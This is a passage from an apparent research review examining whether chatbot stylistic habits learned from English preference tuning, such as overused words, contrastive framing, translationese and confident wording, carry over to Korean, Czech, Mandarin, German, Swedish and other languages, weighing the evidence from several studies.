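Juzek suggests that the languages may share a stage of later training, that English is prominent in the original training text, and that the model represents different languages in a common space. Together, these factors could spread preferences learned from English feedback to words with similar meanings in other languages. This explanation is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare the model with a base model in any language. GPT-4.1 mini might have favoured "betonen" before any preference tuning, or learned it from German training examples.

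The task itself could also produce some of the overlap. The model had to continue news stories without the facts the journalist had. News stories often report officials stressing things, so the model may have fallen back on phrases like "emphasizing the importance of cooperation", which are safe to write about almost any minister in almost any language. The English words whose use grew most in absolute terms fit this explanation. "Importance" rose from 68 continuations to 2,684, and "authority" from 230 to 2,818.

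In English, a lack of facts probably doesn't fully explain why models favour certain words. In Juzek and Ward's study, the tuned version of Llama used "underscore" far more often than the base version on the same kind of task, although neither was given the endings of the biomedical abstracts. A similar comparison in German or Polish would show far more about tuning than a survey of another 34 languages.

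The instructions may also have contributed. The requests to continue were in the language of the news, but the general instructions to act as a helpful assistant appear to have been in English throughout. Yang and colleagues found that English preferences carried over better when part of the input was in English. Juzek tested removing the general instructions in three languages. The rank correlation with the original list was 0.90 in English and Spanish and 0.83 in Czech, so the English instructions can explain only part of the Czech vocabulary.

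It is also unclear how much of the pattern is specific to OpenAI's models. In English, GPT-4.1 mini's ranking of overused words had a correlation of 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini Flash. Repeating the GPT experiment with different sentences gave a correlation of about 0.96. If English raters taught all models the same vocabulary, Gemini's ranking would probably be closer to GPT's. Juzek didn't make these comparisons in other languages, so the agreement across 34 languages has been shown for only one model.

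The words GPT-4.1 mini overuses have also become more common in published news. Juzek tracked the top 20 in each of 34 languages between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their use rose in 26 languages, and the average change across all 34 was +15.1%, while comparison words that the model did not overuse fell by 4.5%. The increase was 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English. These figures depend on how newsrooms use chatbots and which websites the collection covered, so the larger rise in German doesn't mean that the model has a stronger habit there.

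### Korean abstracts

Use of the listed words fell by 22.2% in Korean news, but Korean academic writing has changed sharply. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* covers 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026. For each word, it fits a straight line to the share of abstracts containing the word from 2018 to 2022, then extends the line to get an expected share for 2026.

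Published abstracts reflect the habits of both chatbots and human authors, so the study also had models write Korean abstracts from the titles of 2019 articles. The last two columns of the table show the share of these model-written abstracts that contain each word, for two models. Both were released in 2026 and were asked for abstracts of realistic length.

| Korean word | Expected in 2026 | Observed in 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna drafts | Claude Sonnet 5 drafts |
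|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sisahada* (suggest, imply) | 5.3% | 21.4% | 27% | 41% |
| *hwagindoeda* (be confirmed) | 7.4% | 21.5% | 41% | 33% |
| *gyumyeonghada* (elucidate) | 4.0% | 15.6% | 21% | 35% |
| *gujojeok* (structural) | 2.5% | 15.1% | 2% | 6% |
| *dansunhada* (mere, simple) | 1.1% | 12.3% | 31% | 20% |
| *araboda* (look into) | 5.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The models use most of the rising words often and never use the plain verb *araboda*, whose share has fallen sharply. With 100 drafts per model, a rate near 30% could be off by about 9 points, but this pattern is still clear. Growth before 2023 can't explain the rise, because when the same method was run on 2022, no style word was more than 0.7 points above its expected share.

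The exception is *gujojeok*. Five models wrote or edited Korean abstracts under 16 sets of conditions, and none used the word in more than 6% of the abstracts. Other software may be responsible for its rise, or Korean academics may have started using it more on their own. If they did, part of the rise in the other words could have the same cause.

The habit seems to appear mainly when the model chooses the wording itself. When GPT-5.6 Luna only polished real abstracts from 2019, the share containing *sisahada* rose from 9% to 11%. When it rewrote the same abstracts as if they were rough drafts, the share reached 23%.

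The decline in Korean news doesn't contradict this. Juzek's news data ended in 2024, and the Korean abstracts began to change only in the second half of that year. News and academic argument also favour different words, so a list of chatbot words from one kind of writing can completely miss the habit in another.

### English a year earlier

Most Korean articles also have an English abstract, so the two languages can be compared with the author, journal and subject held fixed. The English abstracts began to change in 2023, about a year before the Korean ones. "Additionally" appeared in 4.3% of the English abstracts that year, compared with an expected 1.9%. In 2024 it appeared in 11.2%, compared with an expected 2.1%.

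The delay in Korean is weak evidence that English habits gradually spread to Korean within the models, because it may only reflect when researchers began using chatbots for each language. They may have trusted chatbots with their English first, or early models may have written Korean too poorly to be useful.

The Korean change appears even in articles whose English abstract has no model vocabulary. The study used 47 Korean words and 47 English words that had risen sharply by 2026. Among articles with none of the English words in their English abstract, the share with at least one of the Korean words rose from about 24% before 2023 to 47% in 2026. Among those with at least one of the English words, the share in 2026 was 67%.

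However, an English abstract can lack these words even if a model wrote it. In tests, between 76% and 95% of the English abstracts that models wrote from titles contained at least one. Correcting for the missed cases gives a Korean share of 21%, 26% or 45% in 2026 among articles whose English no model had touched, depending on which model's miss rate is used. The study interprets this as a reduced but persistent Korean shift, but the two lower figures are about the same as before 2023 and so would mean no shift among these articles. The raw figures therefore show a change in articles whose English has no listed words, but don't reliably show one in articles whose English was written without a model.

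The drafts that models wrote from 2019 titles are better evidence that the Korean vocabulary doesn't depend on an English abstract, because the models wrote directly in Korean and still overused *sisahada*. Most of the surface signs of translated Korean that the study checked also didn't increase in the published abstracts. For example, the plural marker *-deul*, which translators from English tend to use more than Korean writers do, fell from 57.8% of abstracts in 2019 to 32.9% in 2026. English could still have an influence through tuning, because a model tuned on English raters' preferences could apply them when writing directly in Korean.

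### Translated favourites or formal Korean

The study concludes that the rising Korean words are not translations of English favourites such as "delve" and "intricate". Many are Sino-Korean, words of Chinese origin that are used in formal writing. Twelve academic verbs of this kind together appeared 0.40 times per abstract in 2022 and 1.11 times in 2026, counting each verb at most once per abstract. Ten plainer native expressions fell from about 1.1 to 0.80. The people writing the abstracts, or their chatbots, were writing more formally, and the words that mark formality in Korean differ from those that mark it in English.

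According to the study, the only direct match with English is "emphasize", but its word lists suggest a few more. In 2026, "mere" appeared in 3.8% of the English abstracts against 0.1% expected, and its Korean counterpart *dansunhada* had one of the steepest rises. The English word furthest above its expected share was "findings", while the share of Korean abstracts with the phrase for "these results" rose from 1.8% in 2019 to 10.6%. "These findings suggest" and the Korean sentence built on *sisahada* serve the same purpose. But these matches don't show which language influenced the other, because authors may have had models translate their Korean into English.

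The words that chatbots favoured in 2024 look more like translations from English. They include Korean verbs for "explore" and "emphasize", which are fairly close to "delve" and "underscore". In published abstracts these words peaked around 2025 and then declined, and the models' use of them has changed in a similar way.

| Share of Korean drafts containing | GPT-4o mini (2024) | EXAONE 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) |
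|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Contribute" | 77% | 72% | 6% | 20% |
| "Explore" | 33% | 72% | 2% | 6% |
| "Emphasize" | 35% | 53% | 4% | 12% |

GPT-4o mini's drafts were also shorter than the others', so its figures, if anything, understate how often it used these words. English changed at much the same time. Well-known chatbot words from a fixed list of 33, including "delve" and "underscore", appeared in 41% of the English abstracts in 2025 and 32% in 2026.

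When a habit fades in two languages at the same time, a shared cause is more plausible than a separate one in each language. English preference tuning could be that cause, but a new model usually comes with new training data in every language, so other causes are just as possible. EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG AI Research, favoured the same verbs in 2024 as GPT-4o mini. The two companies may have used similar English data, their Korean raters may have had similar tastes, or EXAONE may have been trained on text generated by OpenAI's models.

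On balance, the 2026 vocabulary is closer to formal Korean than to translated English. Meaning could still have carried over, since tuning on English might teach a model to sound careful and significant, which it would then do in Korean with Korean words. Korean training examples that already sound formal would produce the same result without any influence from English.

The study also covered 47,165 Vietnamese abstracts from 2019 to 2025. The verb *nhấn mạnh*, "emphasize", appeared in 4.0% of the 2025 abstracts against an expected 0.4%, a year after the Korean rise began. Words for "comprehensive" and "mechanism" also rose. But the Vietnamese data are much noisier. When the method was tested on 2022, one expression showed a false excess of 9.1 percentage points, well above the 3.7 points for *nhấn mạnh*. The verb's elevenfold increase over its expected share is more convincing, since no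 word in the 2022 test appeared at more than four times its expected share.

### Czech style before and after tuning

Single words are hard to compare across languages. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) measured whole styles instead. They had models continue human texts in English and Czech, then scored the continuations on six dimensions for English and eight for Czech. Each dimension is a group of features that tend to occur together. In English, for example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns both count towards how narrative a text is.

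For each dimension, the researchers took the average difference between the model's continuation and the human one. They divided it by the standard error of the difference between the first and second halves of the human texts, because people don't keep a perfectly constant style either. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the results, the model's overall score is

B = √( b₁² + b₂² + … )

A higher score means a style further from the human one. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human style, with a shift about as small as the one between the two halves of the human texts. Its tuned version failed completely on some texts. Most models wrote English that was less conversational and referred to things more explicitly. In Czech, most wrote text that was more cohesive, more general and more factual, and that addressed the reader less. The tendencies look broadly similar, but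 the English and Czech dimensions come from separate analyses and don't match one to one.

The Czech shifts were much larger. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, and even the worst models in English scored only slightly higher than that. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the score grows with the number of dimensions and texts, and Czech had more of both (676 texts, against 500 in English). If the models strayed equally far in both languages, these two differences would make the Czech score about a third higher, which is probably too little to explain the whole gap. But a larger shift could mean either that the assistant style is stronger in Czech or that the models are worse at imitating Czech writers.

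A comparison of base and tuned models in Czech might separate these explanations, but neither version of Llama produced usable Czech, and the older OpenAI base model was no better. That left GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, in which the model continues a text without further instructions. Its overall distance from human style was similar to that of the chat version. However, Milička and colleagues say in their description of the underlying texts that this model had also been instruction-tuned. The comparison is therefore between two tuned models and can't show how tuning affects Czech style.

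ChatGPT's own system prompt, a long set of English instructions, changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's style considerably in both English and Czech and brought it closer to that of later OpenAI models. With this prompt, the model's English ranked near the bottom for likeness to human writing, while its Czech ranked in the best quarter.

### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin and Korean

Sentence patterns are easier to match between languages than favourite words, because many languages have equivalent constructions. Chinese speakers complain about *bushi X, ershi Y* just as English speakers complain about "it's not X, it's Y". Peng and colleagues found that five commercial chatbots used the Mandarin pattern 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers, though the people and the models were answering different prompts.

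The pattern is sometimes useful. If a user has upgraded a computer's processor without success, it helps to say that the problem is the disk and not the processor. If nobody mentioned the processor, the contrast corrects a mistake nobody made. Peng and colleagues had a language model sort 307 chatbot uses and 33 human uses of the pattern by whether there was a mistake to correct, then audited the labels.

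| | Needed | Correct but unneeded | Wrong or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 45.9% | 52.8% | 1.3% |
| Human writers | 63.6% | 33.3% | 3.0% |

Together, these shares and the difference in density suggest that the chatbots used the pattern unnecessarily about 4 to 15 times as often as people did. This estimate is rough because the human share is based on only 33 examples. It is still the clearest evidence in Mandarin of a rhetorical habit as defined here, because it separates unnecessary uses from useful ones.

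AI judges may help sustain the pattern. The researchers removed the rejected half of the contrast from answers where it served no purpose, then asked two language models which version was better. Claude Sonnet 5.5's preference for the original was 0.630 and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.519, where 0.5 is a tie. Neither model's preference for the contrast was stronger when the context called for it. A developer who used such judges on Chinese answers could therefore strengthen the habit in Chinese without English preference pairs.

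Chatbots have a similar habit in English. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an industry study in which Druck and colleagues compared 10,000 web articles by humans with 90,000 by language models on matching topics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used corrective framing about 12 times as often as the human writers. That category is much broader than the Mandarin one, since it includes "rather than" and "does not", so the two figures don't show that the habit is stronger in English.

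In the journal abstracts, the Korean phrase for "beyond a mere X" rose from 0.12% in 2019 to 4.93% in 2026, about 61 times what the earlier trend predicted. A close variant with "merely" rose far less. Korean chatbots thus seem to share the rhetorical habit of raising a lesser idea in order to go past it, but favour one Korean wording. We would expect this pattern if the meaning carried over from another language, though the abstracts can't show that English was the source.

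The Mandarin pattern can also be compared before and after preference tuning. It became more common at the DPO stage of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two open projects that work mainly in English. This is the most direct sign so far that largely English preference tuning can strengthen a sentence pattern in another language. The comparison does not test English-only tuning, because the projects' data may include Chinese conversations, and nobody retrained the models without them.

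### Lists and punctuation

Layout should carry over easily, since a bulleted list looks the same in Korean as in English. In the Korean study, when EXAONE first wrote abstracts without restrictions, it ignored the requested length and added headings and numbered lists, which don't belong in a Korean abstract. The researcher had to forbid them and remove any that remained. EXAONE could have learned this habit from Korean training examples just as well as from English ones.

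Tuning doesn't always encourage formatting, even in English. In *The Last Fingerprint*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 headings, lists and other formatting features across ten essays, while the tuned version produced only 5. A developer's English tuning could therefore either increase or reduce the use of lists in other languages. The surveys of news and abstracts can't show which happens, because neither kind of text normally contains lists.

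Punctuation is harder to compare than layout. Juzek left it out of the 34-language counts because a human continuation usually had exactly one closing mark, while the model's could vary. Languages also use dashes differently. Russian regularly uses one where English has "is", and Spanish uses them to introduce dialogue. A model that wrote more dashes in Russian than in English might only be following Russian grammar, so a fair test would count the dashes that a Russian editor would remove.

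## Text that reads like a translation from English

Translationese is the strongest alternative to carry-over as an explanation for a chatbot's English-sounding German, because translated training text is so common. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) reports that machine translations make up a large share of web text in lower-resource languages, and that developers widely use them as fine-tuning examples.

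### Two kinds of trace

One of the two parts of translationese is the trace of a particular source language. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, give a classic example from Martin Gellerstam, who introduced the term in 1986. English speakers often put an adjective before a noun that adds little meaning, as in "a silly thing happened". The word-for-word Swedish is "en fånig sak hände", but Swedish writers tend to prefer "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened"). The literal version is correct and clear, but it is more common in translations than in original Swedish.

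The other part comes from translation itself, whatever the source language. Translators tend to make a text simpler, more explicit and more conventional. GPT-5 translated "It's got good bones", said of a house, as "Den har bra grundförutsättningar", roughly "it has good basic prerequisites". This replaces the figure of speech with a plain explanation, without keeping any of the English wording, even though Swedish has a suitable idiom, "Den har bra stomme" ("it has a good frame").

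This second part makes carry-over harder to identify, because chatbots are also explicit and conventional in English, where nothing is translated. A plain, over-explained German answer could reflect either translation effects or the chatbot's general habits.

### Measuring it in what models write

Most research on translationese examines translations. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) instead examines text that models write directly in another language. The study tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both now old, in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto. For the first four languages, each model received the opening sentence of a European Parliament speech and continued it in the same style for about 2,000 tokens. For Pashto, the models wrote the first ten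 sentences of Wikipedia articles. Native speakers wrote the German and Spanish instructions by memorising the task and describing it in their own words, because a translated prompt might have pushed the models towards translated-sounding answers.

The researchers then trained a support vector machine for each language to separate original human writing from human translations. This type of classifier gives each feature of a text a positive or negative weight and labels the text as translated if the weighted sum is above a threshold. The researchers chose superficial features so that the classifiers couldn't rely on a text's topic. These included sentence length, variety of vocabulary, pronouns, punctuation, sequences of parts of speech, and the frequency of each function word (a grammatical word such as "the", "of" or "also"). On human texts not used in training, the classifiers were right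 more than 99% of the time in the four parliamentary languages and 87.5% of the time in Pashto.

It labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated, compared with 56.6% and 34.7% of their Spanish passages. It also labelled all of the two models' German translations of English speeches as translated, so the German they write themselves falls between original and translated German.

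The classifier also flagged some of the models' English, which suggests that it partly detects chatbot style in general. The researchers checked this with a smaller collection of speeches only by confirmed native speakers. With that collection, the classifier flagged little or none of the models' English but still flagged their German 18 to 26 percentage points more often. The difference between the languages therefore seems real, even if the exact percentages depend on the training texts.

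Greek and Pashto were less affected than German and Spanish, which is not what we would expect if translationese came from a poor command of the language. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain fewer translations from English into Greek and Pashto, or that the closeness of German and Spanish to English makes English patterns harder to suppress. Carry-over should also be stronger in German than in Pashto, so the ranking doesn't show which explanation is right. The study leaves open whether the cause is translated training data or models working partly through English.

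Llama's Chinese illustrates the grammar more concretely. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, had models describe the subjects of popular Wikipedia articles and compared their sentences with those in human-written articles. The table shows how often three patterns occurred per 40,000 word sequences.

| Pattern | English example | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama 3.1 8B's Chinese |
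|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, conjunction, adjective | "blue and white" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb | "he was named" | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition | "at the end of" | 300 | 3 | 22 |

Chinese writers often leave out the conjunction between adjectives and use fewer passives. Guo and colleagues chose these patterns to illustrate the English accent, so the counts exaggerate how much the models' Chinese resembles English overall. Qwen2, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, differed more from human Chinese than Llama did on the study's overall measure of grammar, perhaps because Alibaba used more model-generated text in training.

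### The features that readers notice

In the German experiment, the strongest sign of original writing was frequent use of *auch* ("also"; weight −0.327). A typical sign of translation was *äußerst* ("extremely"; weight +0.200). The models largely avoided *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* was closer to that of translators. In general, they avoided the unusual words that mark a translation but didn't match original writing in how often they used ordinary ones.

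Valentini and colleagues plausibly attribute this to preference training. A rater comparing two German answers may well object to an odd word, but is unlikely to notice that *auch* appears too rarely over several pages. Preference tuning would then remove the odd words without correcting the shortage of *auch*.

The researchers also asked native speakers to judge single sentences. The German annotator marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated, although the classifier had flagged most of its passages. The same annotator marked three in eight of Llama's sentences (37.5%). In Spanish, the figure was two in seven (28.6%) for each model. The annotators were members of the research team. Their judgments are also not directly comparable with the classifier's, because one sentence is too short to show how often a model uses a common word.

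More importantly, the study didn't compare the models before and after preference tuning, so its explanation remains a guess. Models might avoid *äußerst* because they have read enough original German. And if the preference data were all in English, no rater would have seen the word, so the explanation would require a preference for natural wording to carry over from English.

Preference tuning can reduce translationese when the preference pairs are designed to target it. Guo and colleagues used Chinese answers from existing fine-tuning datasets as the preferred versions. They had a model translate each answer into English and back to make the rejected version, then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs with DPO. On question answering, the distance between the model's grammar and that of human writers fell from 12.19% to 9.44%. On essays the distance barely changed, from 12.63% to 12.59%, although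 it fell to 11.75% when Qwen2 was used to make the rejected answers.

### Why fine-tuning gets the blame

It is a little surprising that chatbots translate so literally, since their base models are trained on a great deal of natural text. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause. Several models translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, and three professional translators marked every stretch that sounded unnatural because it followed the source too closely. A translation counted as seriously affected if these stretches made up more than a fifth of it.

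By that standard, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones were affected. In one example, a model translated "cats suffer night blindness" with a Chinese verb for suffering that speakers don't normally use for an illness. Asking for a natural style didn't reliably help, and in one comparison GPT-4's share of affected translations rose from 50% to 53%. But when GPT-4 was asked to polish its own translations, the share fell from 43% to 25%, so the model could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

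Li, Zhang and colleagues suspected that supervised fine-tuning had taught models to translate word for word. They sampled 500 translations from a widely used fine-tuning dataset and found that 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones were themselves seriously affected by overly literal translation.

They then fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one on the original translations, one on new translations by GPT-4, and one on the originals after GPT-4 had polished them. The translators ranked the results from 1 (most natural) to 3.

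| Fine-tuning data | Average rank, English to Chinese | Average rank, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The middle row is a control for the effect of learning from a stronger model. If that explained the improvement, GPT-4's fresh translations should have helped as much as its polished ones, but they didn't. So the wording of fine-tuning examples affects how literally a model translates, even without preference tuning. The experiment doesn't rule out effects from the original training data or reinforcement learning, which the researchers left for later work.

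It also concerns translation, where the model is given the source sentence. Kunz and colleagues measured how much that matters in Swedish. They collected 600 film-subtitle sentences that a translation program had turned into translated-sounding Swedish, wrote more idiomatic alternatives, and checked which version 16 models assigned a higher probability. On average, the models gave the idiomatic version the higher probability 51% of the time without the English sentence in the prompt, and 39% of the time with it. A model that answers a Swedish question directly should therefore produce less translated-sounding text than one that translates an English answer.

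### What translated examples teach

Translated fine-tuning examples can also affect a model that is not translating. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, Kunz (2026) tracked Swedish models as they learned to prefer idiomatic sentences over translated-sounding ones. One pair contrasted "Låt oss ta en titt", a literal version of "let us take a look", with "Kom så kollar vi", literally "come then we check". The models learned this preference more slowly than they learned grammar. When Kunz then fine-tuned them on instructions machine-translated from English, they lost much of the preference early on, while their grammar scores declined only slightly.

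The later Swedish study includes figures for a version of Llama 3 that AI Sweden, a national AI centre, had trained further on Scandinavian text. On 134 of the clearest pairs, the base version favoured the idiomatic sentence 81% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 59%.

An earlier comparison suggests that translated examples may do more harm through what they leave out. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned eight base models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese on either examples written by native speakers or the same number translated from English. Models trained on the native examples did better on tests originally written in the language and on some tasks that required them to write an answer. The choice of examples made little difference on multiple-choice and mathematics tests that came from English, so a developer who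 used only such tests could miss the problem.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues translated the native Chinese and Russian examples into English and back, which kept their content but added errors from two rounds of translation. On a test of Chinese knowledge, models trained on these examples still beat those trained on translations of English examples. The Russian results were mixed. The researchers conclude that missing local knowledge probably matters more than faulty wording. But their tests measured accuracy and overall quality, and a model can answer correctly in wording that no native speaker of Swedish or Chinese would use.

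Kunz's work on the "dialects" of translationese shows that translated text differs depending on its source language. Kunz trained small English models on text that Google's Gemma 3 27B had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with a model trained on the same amount of original English. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on original English picked out the grammatical sentence in 75.4% of test pairs, while the models trained on translations scored between 69.0% (from Javanese) and 74.4% (from Swedish). The models trained on translations were also worse at predicting ordinary English web text.

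Models trained on translations from languages with grammar closer to English tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.61. The rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few languages may account for much of the first correlation. Models were also better at predicting translations from languages similar to their own source language, so traces of a source language can survive both translation and training. These models were very small and learned English from translated text. But a large chatbot that has also been trained on billions of words of original German may be less affected.

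### Telling translationese from a carried-over habit

The two explanations make different predictions, which suggests ways to test them.

| Question | Translationese | Carried-over habit |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it show? | Grammar, function words and literal idioms | Emphasis, reassurance, agreement and other choices of stance |
| Is it there before preference tuning? | Yes | No, or less often |
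| Does it survive in fully idiomatic prose? | No, apart from the general effects of translating | Yes |
| What happens if developers replace translated German examples with native ones? | It declines | It changes little |
| What happens if developers rebalance the English preference pairs? | It changes little | It declines |

The Swedish subtitle experiment bears on the second row. It compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. When the models were not shown the English sentence, the base models favoured the idiomatic version 50.9% of the time on average and the tuned ones 51.4%. Tuning thus barely changed how often the models favoured translationese, which fits the prediction. The experiment measured which of two given sentences a model assigns a higher probability rather than what it writes, but the same comparison would be easy to run on free writing.

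Two invented sentences show how the first and third rows work. Suppose that a user asks in German why a spreadsheet formula gives an error, and two chatbots reply:

- "Nimm einen Blick auf Zeile 4." ("Take a look at row 4.")
- "Keine Sorge, das passiert jedem: In Zeile 4 fehlt eine Klammer." ("Don't worry, it happens to everyone: row 4 is missing a bracket.")

In the first sentence, *nimm* ("take") copies the English idiom. German speakers "throw" a look, so they would write *wirf einen Blick*. The sentence is translationese, but it shows no rhetorical habit because it contains no reassurance, praise or added emphasis. The second sentence is ordinary German, but it reassures a user who showed no sign of worry. If the chatbot does this regularly, it has a rhetorical habit. Stock phrases with their own local wording, like the Chinese reassurance "catch you steadily", belong in the same category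 as the second sentence.

Chatbot vocabulary can also spread while most signs of translated text do not, as happened in Korean journal abstracts.

Unidiomatic German such as "Nimm einen Blick" is good evidence of English influence on wording, but idiomatic German such as "Keine Sorge" is weak evidence of carry-over, because a good translator would also use it for "Don't worry." A model fine-tuned on thousands of well-translated English chatbot answers could learn the reassurance from them and express it in flawless German. Idiomatic prose therefore rules out only clumsy translation. Ruling out good translation as well would take something like the two-copy test.

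### Where the explanations overlap

Literal translation can change how a sentence comes across. In the subtitle data, GPT-5 translated "Why don't you go get some sleep?", which was meant kindly, as "Varför går du inte och sover lite?" According to Kunz and colleagues, the Swedish sounds questioning rather than caring. A researcher counting caring remarks could therefore find fewer in a chatbot's Swedish than in its English and conclude that the habit had only partly carried over, when the difference came from literal wording. Emphasis can also overlap with translationese. The German word *äußerst* is both an intensifier and a mark of translated text.

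The explanations are hardest to separate when developers translate the preference data. Some early multilingual projects translated English preference pairs and kept the original verdicts. Both answers in such a pair contain translationese, so training on the verdict does little to encourage or discourage it. But if the English raters preferred the more reassuring answer, a model trained on the German translation learns that preference directly from German text. This isn't carry-over by the strict definition, because the tuning takes place in German, but users would see the same result.

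Preference pairs that set a translated answer against one written directly in the target language can reduce translationese while teaching the model other habits. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* used pairs of this kind. One answer was written in English by Cohere's Command and then translated, and the other was written directly in the target language by Command R+, a more multilingual model. The translated answer came out worse in 91% of cases, so the pairs taught the tuned model to avoid translationese, as intended. They also taught it to write more like Command R+, including any mannerisms that model had. The corrected translations in *CAPO* target translation faults more narrowly, because the preferred answer is a human edit of the rejected one.

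Polishing with a chatbot carries a similar risk. *Lost in Literalism* includes a German sentence praising amplifiers for an authenticity that is "absolutely impressive". The model trained on the original translations misread a German verb and wrote that the amplifiers "wait with an authenticity". The model trained on examples polished by GPT-4 wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity that is truly astounding", which is better English but sounds much more like a chatbot. One sentence is weak evidence, but a developer who uses a chatbot to clean up translated German examples could remove the translationese and add a rhetorical habit at the same time.

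## Confidence, hedging and reassurance

Carry-over is harder to detect in tone than in vocabulary, because languages differ in how much doubt, warmth and deference is normal. A chatbot overuses a word like "underscore" if it writes it far more often than people do, but "I think" can express real doubt in one language and ordinary politeness in another. A chatbot that hedged equally often in English and Japanese might sound suitably careful in English and blunt in Japanese. Comparing hedging rates across languages is therefore not enough to identify carry-over, since a difference may only reflect local norms of politeness. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing a model's prose with human language that serves a similar purpose and audience, which for tone means a separate human baseline in each language.

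Linguists have documented such differences for expressions of certainty, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) draws on their research. English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure". Japanese speakers more often use weak ones such as "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers tend to use strong ones. If English-speaking raters reward confident answers, as some earlier research suggests, preference tuning could make a model sound more certain in Japanese than Japanese speakers normally do.

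### Confident answers in five languages

Models rarely express a level of confidence unprompted, so Rathi and colleagues elicited it with examples. They asked ten people per language for expressions of certainty and uncertainty, and put the ten most common into example answers, half of them certain and half uncertain. Given these examples, three models from 2024 answered 7,494 multiple-choice knowledge questions in each language. Human raters sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on their ratings did the same for two versions of Llama 3.1.

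The table compares how often two of the models were wrong overall with how often they were wrong when they used a strong expression.

| Language | GPT-4o, all answers | GPT-4o, strong expressions | Llama 3.1 8B, all answers | Llama 3.1 8B, strong expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| French | 23.7% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| German | 22.2% | 15.4% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
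| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% | 68.7% | 69.6% |

Rathi and colleagues conclude that models are more overconfident outside English, since more of their confident answers are wrong, but the models also make more mistakes outside English overall. When GPT-4o used strong expressions, its chance of error was 7 or 8 percentage points lower in four languages and about 6 points lower in Mandarin, so these expressions were about equally informative in every language. Llama's were almost uninformative in all of them. The higher error rates among confident answers therefore mostly show that the models knew less in these languages and didn't adjust their wording enough to compensate. Llama's German results deserve little weight because its 77% error rate is no better than guessing among four options.

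The frequency with which the models used each kind of expression is more relevant to carry-over. GPT-4o used a weak expression in only 4% of its English answers, compared with 9% in French and 59% in Japanese. It used a strong expression in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. These differences broadly match the norms that linguists describe.

The match may be partly due to the method. Every prompt included five certain and five uncertain expressions supplied by speakers of the language being tested. If the Japanese examples were milder than the English ones, a model could look well adapted just by copying them. So the experiment shows that GPT-4o can follow local norms when given local examples, but it could hedge differently in an ordinary Japanese conversation. The raters also agreed only moderately about what counted as strong, and they agreed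 least in Mandarin.

### What a shared push towards confidence would look like

Differences in how much a model hedges across languages do not rule out carry-over. English tuning could make the model more confident in every language and still leave large differences between them, because its confidence varied by language before tuning.

A survey of finished models can't show how much English preference tuning changed hedging in other languages, because it doesn't include the rates from before tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model hedges in 30% of its English answers and 70% of its Japanese ones before tuning, and that English preference pairs then halve the odds of a hedged answer in both languages. The odds fall from 0.43 to 0.21 in English and from 2.33 to 1.17 in Japanese, so the model now hedges 18% of the time in English and 54% in Japanese. Because it still hedges three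 times as often in Japanese, someone who surveyed only the finished model might conclude that it had adapted well. Yet hedging fell by 16 points in Japanese and 12 in English, so the carry-over ratio is about 1.3.

GPT-4o's results count against the idea that English tuning gives a chatbot the same level of confidence in every language. They don't show whether GPT-4o would hedge even more in Japanese without English tuning. Rathi and colleagues raise the concern that English norms of confidence may influence other languages, but they did not compare models before and after tuning.

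The scoring instructions for Apertus 1.5 favour confident answers in every language, which is one way English rhetorical habits could carry over into other languages. A Japanese answer that ends with a polite "I think" could lose a point for wording that a Japanese reader would find normal.

### How much people rely on confident wording

The same wording can also affect readers differently depending on the language. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

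| Language | Relied on answers with strong expressions | GPT-4o wrong when using strong expressions | Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
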